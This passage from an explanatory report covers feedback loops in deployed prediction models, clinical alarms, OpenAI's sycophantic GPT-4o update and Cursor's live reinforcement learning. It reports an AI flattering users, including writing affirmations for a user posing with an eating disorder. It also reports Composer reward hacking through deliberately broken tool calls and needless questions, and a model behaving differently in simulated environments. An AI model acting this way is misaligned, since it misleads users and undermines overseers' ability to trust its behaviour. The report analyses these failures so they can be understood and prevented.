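This is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces. Because θ appears twice, a developer can lower the risk either by fitting the current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by shifting the data towards something easier to predict, which they call steering.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

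Suppose a shop gives a product more shelf space when it forecasts higher sales, and weekly sales turn out to be 10 plus half the forecast. A first forecast of 0 leads to sales of 10. The shop retrains its model, forecasts 10 and sells 15. The next forecasts are 15 and 17.5, and they continue to approach 20, with the gap halving each round. A forecast of 20 is stable because it produces sales of 10 + 10 = 20.

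If we replace the half with another number, b, for the strength of the forecast's effect, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by b. The result therefore depends on whether b is larger or smaller than one. A negative b represents a self-defeating forecast, where a higher forecast leads to a lower outcome.

| Effect of the forecast (b) | Forecasts after the first, which is 0 | Result |
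|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Grows by 10 every round |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows faster every round |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |

With b = 1.5, this is a runaway loop. In a real shop, growth would stop when the shelves or the customers ran out, and the formula would no longer apply.

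Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their condition for convergence uses three quantities:

- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount.
- **γ (strong convexity)** measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best-fitting model.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the data or the model changes.

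If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. In the shop example, with squared error, γ equals β and ε is the size of b, so the condition holds when b lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. The error functions of neural networks are generally not strongly convex, so the guarantee does not cover most modern AI systems.

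In one simulation, a lender's applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. The simulation started from a real credit dataset, but the applicants' reactions were assumed. Retraining the scoring model converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to converge when they reacted strongly.

The hospital alarm has no stable point. An estimate just below 20% leads to a deterioration rate of 30%, and an estimate just above 20% leads to a rate of 15%, so no estimate matches the outcome it causes. This happens because the outcome jumps at the threshold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a 1954 result, by Grunberg and Modigliani and separately by Herbert Simon, that a public forecast can come true despite its own influence if the outcome responds to it continuously, without such jumps.

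### Why a stable, accurate model can still be harmful

The hospital could remove the jump by responding gradually. Suppose staff treat none of these patients when their estimated risk is 10%, all of them when it is 30%, and a steadily rising share in between. Retraining now converges to an estimate of 21.4%, which is correct because 21.4% of the patients do deteriorate. But at that estimate, staff treat only 57% of the patients. If they treated everyone, 15% would deteriorate.

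Stability means only that the data gives no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The hospital's data cannot show how patients would have fared under a different model, because no other model was in use.

Minimising performative risk can be harmful too. Suppose that, without any predictions, 60% of one group of students and 40% of another would pass a course. Teachers give more help to students with good predictions and less to the others, which raises or lowers each group's pass rate by a quarter of the distance between its prediction and 50%. Under a formula from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable model predicts pass rates of 63.3% and 36.7%, and those are the rates it produces. The model with the lowest performative risk, measured by squared error, predicts 70% and 30% and produces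 pass rates of 65% and 35%. Although its predictions are exaggerated, its risk is lower because they push the groups' pass rates further apart, which makes individual results easier to predict. They also reduce the weaker group's pass rate.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can closely match the outcomes they cause, on average, and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, if an event's probability always becomes whatever the forecaster announces, a forecast of 50% will be right on average but will make each outcome as hard to predict as a coin toss.

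Researchers disagree about what developers should do with this influence. Fybish and Susnjak summarise two positions described by Khosrowi. One treats a prediction's influence as a possible way to improve outcomes, while the other tries to counteract it. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory because the first may make predictions less credible and the second may give up real benefits. In the hospital, counteracting the influence would make little sense if it stopped the alarm from saving patients.

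### Accurate predictions that lead to worse treatment

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this can happen in medicine even without retraining. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

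Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. After introducing the model, the hospital treats only patients with slow-growing tumours. Their six-month survival rate stays at 60%, but the rate for patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 20%.

The usual measure of accuracy, AUC, improves from 0.60 to 0.71 in this example. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who survived above one who died, counting ties as half. It rises because the 20 additional deaths are in the group for which the model already predicted worse survival.

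Another measure, calibration, would reveal that something had changed. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. Here the model still predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. If the hospital responds by retraining the model, the prediction drops to 20% and the warning sign disappears. The new model is accurate, well calibrated and stable, but patients with fast-growing tumours still get no radiotherapy because the treatment policy hasn't changed.

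van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has not usefully changed treatment. Either doctors treat the same patients as before or the change affects only patients for whom treatment makes no difference. Good calibration in both periods may therefore reassure a hospital about a model that has had no effect.

Whether a change in AUC is a good sign depends on how doctors treated patients before they had the model. The table gives van Amsterdam and colleagues' results for a simple case with two groups of patients, one of which gets a different treatment once doctors start using the model.

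| Before the model | With the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat everyone | Treat high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat low-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat low-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The original hospital alarm belongs in the first row, where successful treatment makes the model look less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by AUC alone might therefore withdraw it. The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row.

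In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them AUC rose by more than 0.1. The experiments used no patient data, and the proofs assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The results show that an accurate model can still cause harm, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

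Three studies have tested the effect of updating a model, using real patients' records and simulated decisions. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studied self-fulfilling predictions using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, in which about 10% of patients died. In the simulation, a model predicts death and doctors respond by giving palliative care, which relieves symptoms but does not try to cure. If the prediction is wrong, the patient dies because of the change in care, and the prediction appears correct in the records. The next model trains on those records.

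Without this feedback, updating the model each year worked better than leaving it alone. With feedback, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) performed worse when updated than when left unchanged after its first training. In another test, Adam and colleagues set the initial false-positive rate at 20%, meaning the model wrongly predicted death for a fifth of the patients who would have survived. The rate kept rising with further updates while AUC stayed steady. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay the same when everyone's estimated risk rises and more survivors cross the threshold for palliative care.

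The main results assumed that doctors followed every prediction. When simulated doctors accepted only 50% to 90% of them, false positives generally rose more slowly. Retraining on only the previous year's data was one of the worst update strategies when there was feedback, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital practice.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied which design choices make this worse. They trained models to predict death within 48 hours, updated them every year and tested each one on the following year's patients. They again assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death came true.

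Choosing the alarm threshold that gave the best initial F1 score, a common performance measure, produced a false-positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold reduced the rate to 9% and performed better on average after 2002. With an initial false-positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simpler model with less capacity to fit the false labels. At an initial rate of 10%, model size made no clear difference.

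In the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues also tried to find the corrupted records automatically, using two other datasets on income and credit risk. None of their three methods worked well. The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to discard every new record in which the model had predicted death. This keeps most of the model's errors out of its training data, but the model then learns little from the new patients it rates as most at risk. If a new treatment greatly improves their chances, the model's predictions may not reflect it.

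*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) examines the self-defeating case, in which a correct warning leads to effective treatment. The study simulated the use of models with 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, varying how often staff followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in the first five days after admission (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023).

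Vaid and colleagues fixed the models' sensitivity at 90%, so that they caught nine in ten of the patients who would have the outcome. They then measured specificity, the share of the other patients for whom the model correctly gave no warning. Lower specificity means more false alarms. They tested three situations:

- **Retraining:** A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of specificity after one round of retraining.
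- **Building a second model later:** A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of specificity if its developers trained it after a kidney-injury model had already influenced treatment.
- **Using two models at once:** Each model reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The second result is important because the developers of a new model may not know that an older one has shaped their data. A warning about kidney injury can prevent both the injury and the patient's death, so it also changes the link between early symptoms and death. Checking each model only for its own feedback loop would miss this effect of one model on another's data.

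Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation they simulated. They acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model's advice or how much the resulting treatment will help. The simulations therefore give a range of possible losses rather than a forecast for a particular hospital. The three studies are also not fully independent, because they all used records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

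*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes an acceptance gate, a check that an update must pass before it replaces the current model. The gate is intended to block false improvements. Its clinical evaluation was retrospective, and past records cannot show how doctors would respond to a new model's predictions.

### Recording treatment and estimating its effect

The simplest remedy is to record what the model predicted, whether staff saw the prediction, and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need such records to keep predictive models usable. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that Vaid also wants health systems to track every patient affected by a model's predictions.

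In the original hospital example, these records would show that staff had treated all 1,000 flagged patients. If a clinical trial has found that the treatment halves the risk, the hospital can double the observed 15% to recover the untreated risk of 30%, and the alarm then stays on.

Records alone are not enough to estimate how many patients would deteriorate without treatment, because staff usually choose whom to treat. Suppose they treat the 600 patients who look sickest, of whom 240 would deteriorate untreated, and leave 400 others, of whom 60 deteriorate. Treatment halves the 240 to 120. The records then show deterioration in 20% of treated patients and 15% of untreated ones, so comparing the two groups makes treatment look harmful. Using only the untreated patients to estimate everyone's risk would give 15% and switch off the alarm again. Because the trial showed that treatment halves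 deteriorations, the hospital can double the 120 to 240, add the 60, and correctly estimate that 300 of the 1,000 patients would deteriorate untreated.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. These are simple causal models, which represent how an action changes an outcome as well as which events tend to occur together. Such a model would give doctors each patient's expected risk with and without treatment. In the cancer example, this would direct radiotherapy to the patients whose survival it improves.

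*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as a cause of the outcome, alongside the patient's characteristics. But if the hospital sounds the alarm for every patient with certain symptoms, its records contain no similar patients without an alarm, so it cannot separate the effect of the symptoms from the effect of the alarm. To do so, it needs evidence from elsewhere, an assumption about how the two effects combine, or some variation in which patients trigger an alarm.

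### The ethical cost of withholding an alert

Withholding alerts for a random group of patients creates that variation. The model still calculates their risk, but staff do not see it, so the patients' outcomes show what happens without the alert. Staff may still notice that a patient is getting worse, so the hospital is measuring risk under ordinary care rather than risk without treatment. That is usually the right comparison for deciding whether an alert is useful.

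Withholding alerts to measure the risk can seriously harm patients. Suppose the hospital withholds alerts for 100 of its 1,000 flagged patients and, as before, patients without an alert get no early treatment. About 30 of these 100 patients will deteriorate instead of 15. The hospital would estimate the untreated risk at 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is just precise enough to establish that the risk is above the 20% threshold. If it withheld only 20 alerts, the expected harm would fall to three additional deteriorations, but the margin of error would grow to about 20 points and the hospital could not tell whether to keep the alarm on.

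The patients without alerts bear the risk, while later patients get most of the benefit. If the hospital retrains its model every year, it may need a new group without alerts every year. Withholding alerts is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether they help. Once good evidence shows that the alerts prevent deaths, a hospital that withholds them knowingly exposes some patients to greater risk to maintain its model.

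van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to introduce. Some caregivers, chosen at random, get access to the model and others do not, and researchers compare the outcomes of their patients. A hospital group that cannot introduce the system everywhere at once could choose the order at random, so that the comparison uses a delay that would have occurred anyway. Comparing patients before and after the introduction is easier, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the result.

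Adam and colleagues (2020) argue that clinics would not accept randomised decisions from a model, because doctors might stop trusting a system that gave different advice for two similar patients. Randomising by ward or hospital avoids some of this inconsistency, since each doctor either has the system or does not. Clinics could also withhold alerts only for patients just above the threshold, whom a missed alert would usually harm least. That reduces the harm but gives little information about the patients at highest risk, for whom a mistaken update would be most dangerous.

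## What goes wrong when a model is updated on its users' reactions?

Many consumer products learn from whether their users seem pleased, whereas a hospital model learns from what happens to patients. Users know things the developer doesn't, such as whether an answer solved their problem, but they also tend to reward flattery and can't object to faults they haven't noticed. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes programming tools, have both published accounts of how training on users' reactions went wrong. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, and Cursor found its coding model exploiting gaps in a reward system based on live use.

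### How several small changes made GPT-4o sycophantic

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Other replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

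In the simplest way of combining several reward signals, a response's total score is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …,

where each r is the rating from one signal and each w is that signal's weight. OpenAI does not give its own formula or weights, but says that a primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the April update included changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the influence of the primary signal.

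Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model could answer frankly or flatteringly. The primary signal puts the frank answer 10 points ahead. Three separate changes each give the flattering answer 4 extra points. With any one of them, the frank answer still leads by 6 points, and with any two it leads by 2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2. The third change therefore reverses the direction of training. (The example treats every change as if it added to the reward, which is a simplification for memory and fresher data.)

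Testing the changes separately would miss this. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments independently before combining them into one model. It can't try every combination, since 20 adjustments can be combined in more than a million ways. The practical safeguard is to test the combined model for the right faults.

The thumbs signal was a plausible addition because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since it may mean that the answer was correct or that the user enjoyed being agreed with. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. Someone who has just described their business plan, for example, isn't a neutral judge of a reply that praises it.

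Drawing on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. None of these accounts compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so they don't establish how much of the flattery the signal caused.

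### Why four kinds of review did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

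The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. They did not cover excessive praise of ordinary users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

Expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem but did not formally test for it.

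Users in the A/B test liked the new version. Four employees told the newspaper that people preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Despite the testers' subjective unease, OpenAI launched the version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were both a training signal and one of the test's measures. If flattery earns approval during training, it will probably earn approval in the test too. A separate measure, such as how often the model corrects users' factual mistakes, could have shown whether flattery was making its answers less accurate.

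### A rollback to a version with the same fault

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored it for two days. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the older version before paying users.

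The system prompt was quick to change, but OpenAI later acknowledged that such prompts affect a model's output less than further training does. Replacing the model was a stronger remedy, provided the replacement was sound. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG internally, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

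A rollback depends on knowing when a fault began. The April version was flattering enough to provoke public complaints within days, but the milder March version had stayed in use for weeks. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

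Users also had little warning that the model's manner would change. The release note quoted by BGR described "subtle changes to the way it responds" as making the model more proactive, but it did not mention agreeableness.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, consider an opt-in trial before release, and announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

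OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's safety testing, gives the clearest evidence of follow-through. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

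The live measurements matter because a model can improve on prepared prompts without improving in use. But they were preliminary, and all these results depend on how well the scoring detects sycophancy. If OpenAI used similar scoring for training and testing, the tests would probably miss the same forms of flattery that training missed.

In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. It reported that working with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, having first planned to do so in August 2025. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at the time, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

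It's less clear how far OpenAI reduced its reliance on users' approval. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but doesn't describe the new method. It also says OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI also continuously trained GPT-5's router, the software that chooses which model answers a question, on signals such as users' preferences and their decisions to switch models.

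The fact that users return can be evidence that a product is useful, but it was also part of the evidence in favour of the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

In keeping with OpenAI's promise to announce subtle changes, an entry in its *Model Release Notes* for 28 May 2026 describes style changes to GPT-5.5 Instant, including fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses.

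A release in August 2026 tested the promise about blocking launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports simulated conversations in which an adversarial user tries to draw out harmful responses. In the self-harm test, the share of messages that broke policy rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses in its online experiment, so it released the model and said it would monitor the discrepancy.

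This decision had better evidence behind it than the one in April 2025, because the online experiment measured harmful responses as well as users' approval. The new model also did better on the self-harm test than the May version had. But the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and an experiment on ordinary traffic may contain few conversations like them. Both results can be correct if the model behaves well for most users and worse for a small group at high risk. The report has no separate section on sycophancy, so it gives no figure to compare with GPT-5's.

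### A reward signal that spread goblins

A less serious incident shows how long a misdirected reward can go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI meant the signal to encourage playful language, but in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the signal tended to score answers containing the creatures higher than answers to the same problem without them.

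ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some rewarded answers contain the habit, and the model repeats the habit more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as training examples, which strengthens the habit.

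OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% following the release of GPT-5.1. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the same pattern. The original reward came from OpenAI's own scoring, not from users' clicks, so removing user feedback would not have prevented the problem.

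### Cursor's model learns from live use

Cursor trains on a different kind of reaction. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next change to a piece of code, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

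0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets more reward on average by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and by staying silent when p is below it. Cursor's actual reward also depends on factors such as the size of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions.

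The method needs data from the current model, because it estimates how to improve a model from that model's own actions. Once training changes the model, the old data no longer fits the calculation exactly. Cursor therefore released new Tab versions frequently, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy each one and collect the next batch of reactions.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that can carry out longer programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle of about five hours:

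1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from people's use of the current version.
2. It converts their reactions into reward signals.
3. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.
4. It runs automated tests to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

Live training addresses a weakness of simulated training. Developers can closely reproduce a programmer's computer, but find it much harder to simulate the programmer. Models may also behave differently in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and try tricks in the fake one to raise its reward.

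In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These are modest improvements in things users plausibly care about, though an edit can also remain because nobody has found its flaw. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how long an edit had to remain to count.

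### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit two gaps in its rewards. This is reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

One gap involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer began issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

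Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call neither gains nor loses points. Training makes penalised attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, unpenalised ones become more likely. This could lead to more broken calls even though Cursor never rewarded one directly. The company fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

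The other gap let Composer avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is sometimes the right response, but the reward never penalized further questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen sharply.

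Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, and the rule works as intended there because a programmer who hasn't asked for a suggestion loses little when none appears. Someone who has asked Composer to repair a program does lose something if it only asks questions, so the same rule can be exploited in Composer.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users, who want working software, are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

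That condition is hard to meet because a reward hack occurs when the reward fails to capture what somebody wants. Cursor's two examples don't show users reporting the fault. The company found the excessive questions by monitoring the rate of edits, and it doesn't explain how it discovered the broken tool calls. Live use produced the evidence, but staff still had to measure the right thing and recognise the problem.

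The argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly. If code won't run, a programmer can delete it or complain, and Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Other faults produce misleading reactions:

| Fault | Likely immediate reaction | Likely effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not run | The user deletes it or complains | Discourages the fault |
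| Code works but has a hidden security flaw | The user keeps it | Encourages similar code |
| An answer flatters the user's bad idea | The user approves | Encourages flattery |
| Code works now but is hard to maintain | The user keeps it | May encourage similar code |

Suppose an attacker finds the security flaw three weeks later. At one update every five hours, Cursor could have released about 100 versions by then, many of them trained on the user's decision to keep the code. Cursor would then need to trace the flaw back to the original suggestion and correct the reward.

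The GPT-4o case partly supports the argument, because users in the A/B test approved of the sycophantic version and their measured reactions hid the fault. It is also a partial counterexample, because users exposed the fault within days of the full release by complaining publicly. Their complaints contained information that the trial's summary figures had missed. A developer therefore needs to read what users say as well as count their reactions, though even that may not reveal harm to people who are happy with the system. A reward based on approval may also teach some systems to target users who are easy to please.

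Cursor expects the delay between action and feedback to grow as its models take on longer tasks. Users may respond only every few hours, but they will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Each reaction could therefore be more informative, though it would still not reflect defects that appear after the user accepts the work.

### What faster updates change

Frequent updates let a developer correct a known fault quickly, so users may have a plainly bad version for only a few hours. They also keep the training data close to the current model's behaviour, which Jackson and colleagues say reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

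The same speed leaves less time for slow review. OpenAI took from Thursday to Sunday to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. A model updated every five hours could go through about 14 versions in that time. It was expert testers who had sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o. Jackson and colleagues describe automated tests before each Composer release, but do not mention experts trying every version by hand.

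Small changes can also accumulate without any single update failing a test. Suppose some quality that users don't readily notice, such as how often the model checks for security problems, falls by 0.2% with each update. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would probably dismiss that as noise. After 100 updates the total decline would be about 18%, because 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. Comparing new versions with a fixed older one would make the decline easier to see, provided the developer measured that quality.

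Reward hacking can also occur in slower, simulated training. While building the later Composer 2.5, Cursor found that creating simulated tasks on a large scale could cause unexpected reward hacking. The choice between live and simulated training therefore depends partly on which errors the developer can better detect.

### What users know that models miss

Abandoning user feedback would also discard useful information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether feedback helps models correct faults they would otherwise miss. A model introduced four kinds of error into each of 500 answers to difficult questions, making 2,000 faulty answers. One kind of error removed a crucial detail, for instance by changing a database command that deleted inactive accounts into one that deleted every account.

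Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback explaining how to fix the errors. The larger model had also introduced the errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations.

| Model and data | Faults fixed without feedback | Faults fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, introduced errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
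| Smaller model, introduced errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Detailed feedback helped most. In a smaller test with introduced errors, telling the larger model only that a problem existed raised its success rate from 86.3% to 89.7%, while a full explanation raised it to 95.6%. A thumbs-down, like the shorter message, can show a developer that something is wrong, but a written correction gives much more information about what to change.

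The study also found that AI judges often failed to recognise the benefit. The researchers selected cases in which the larger model had fixed the fault only when given feedback, then asked a stronger model to choose between the answers written with and without feedback. The judge chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of cases with introduced errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. Judges tended to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance. A developer who replaced users with AI judges could therefore lose information that users were best placed to provide.

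The title's claim that models "can not" detect this signal is too strong, since the larger model fixed most faults without help. The results from real conversations are also less certain than those with introduced errors. Automated scoring of whether a fault had been fixed agreed well with human checks on introduced errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but poorly on real conversations (0.24).

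Another problem with real feedback is that users can be wrong. Revised answers were scored on whether they addressed the feedback, so a model that gave in to a mistaken user could count as fixing a fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this measure an approximation when the feedback is real. They also filtered out feedback that reflected personal preferences, such as a request to make a recipe vegan, and kept only 47.9% of the cases. They revised individual answers and did not retrain a model, but they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

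*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty of learning from user feedback as a "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". Feedback that differs sharply from what a model would expect may contain valuable knowledge the model lacks, or it may reflect a user's mistake or bias. The model cannot reliably tell which, because recognising the valuable feedback would require the knowledge it is missing.

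One method asks the model to predict how an answer should improve, then compares the prediction with rules drawn from users' feedback. If the prediction and the rules are close, the method trains an add-on module to answer similar questions directly, and keeps the module only if it passes a further test. If they are far apart, or the module fails the test, the method trains a separate critic that suggests revisions to the model's draft. This limits the damage from bad feedback without discarding all the surprising feedback.

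Feedback can be unsound even when the model and its users agree. If both favour flattering answers, the model may accurately predict that users will prefer them, and a method that relies on agreement could treat the feedback as low-risk. Detecting that error requires evidence from outside the exchange, such as a fact-check or a measure of how the user fared later.

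## Can a model learn to exploit the people who rate it?

OpenAI's flattering update and Composer's needless questions affected users in general, which made the faults easier to notice. A model could also learn to behave badly only towards the people who reward it for doing so.

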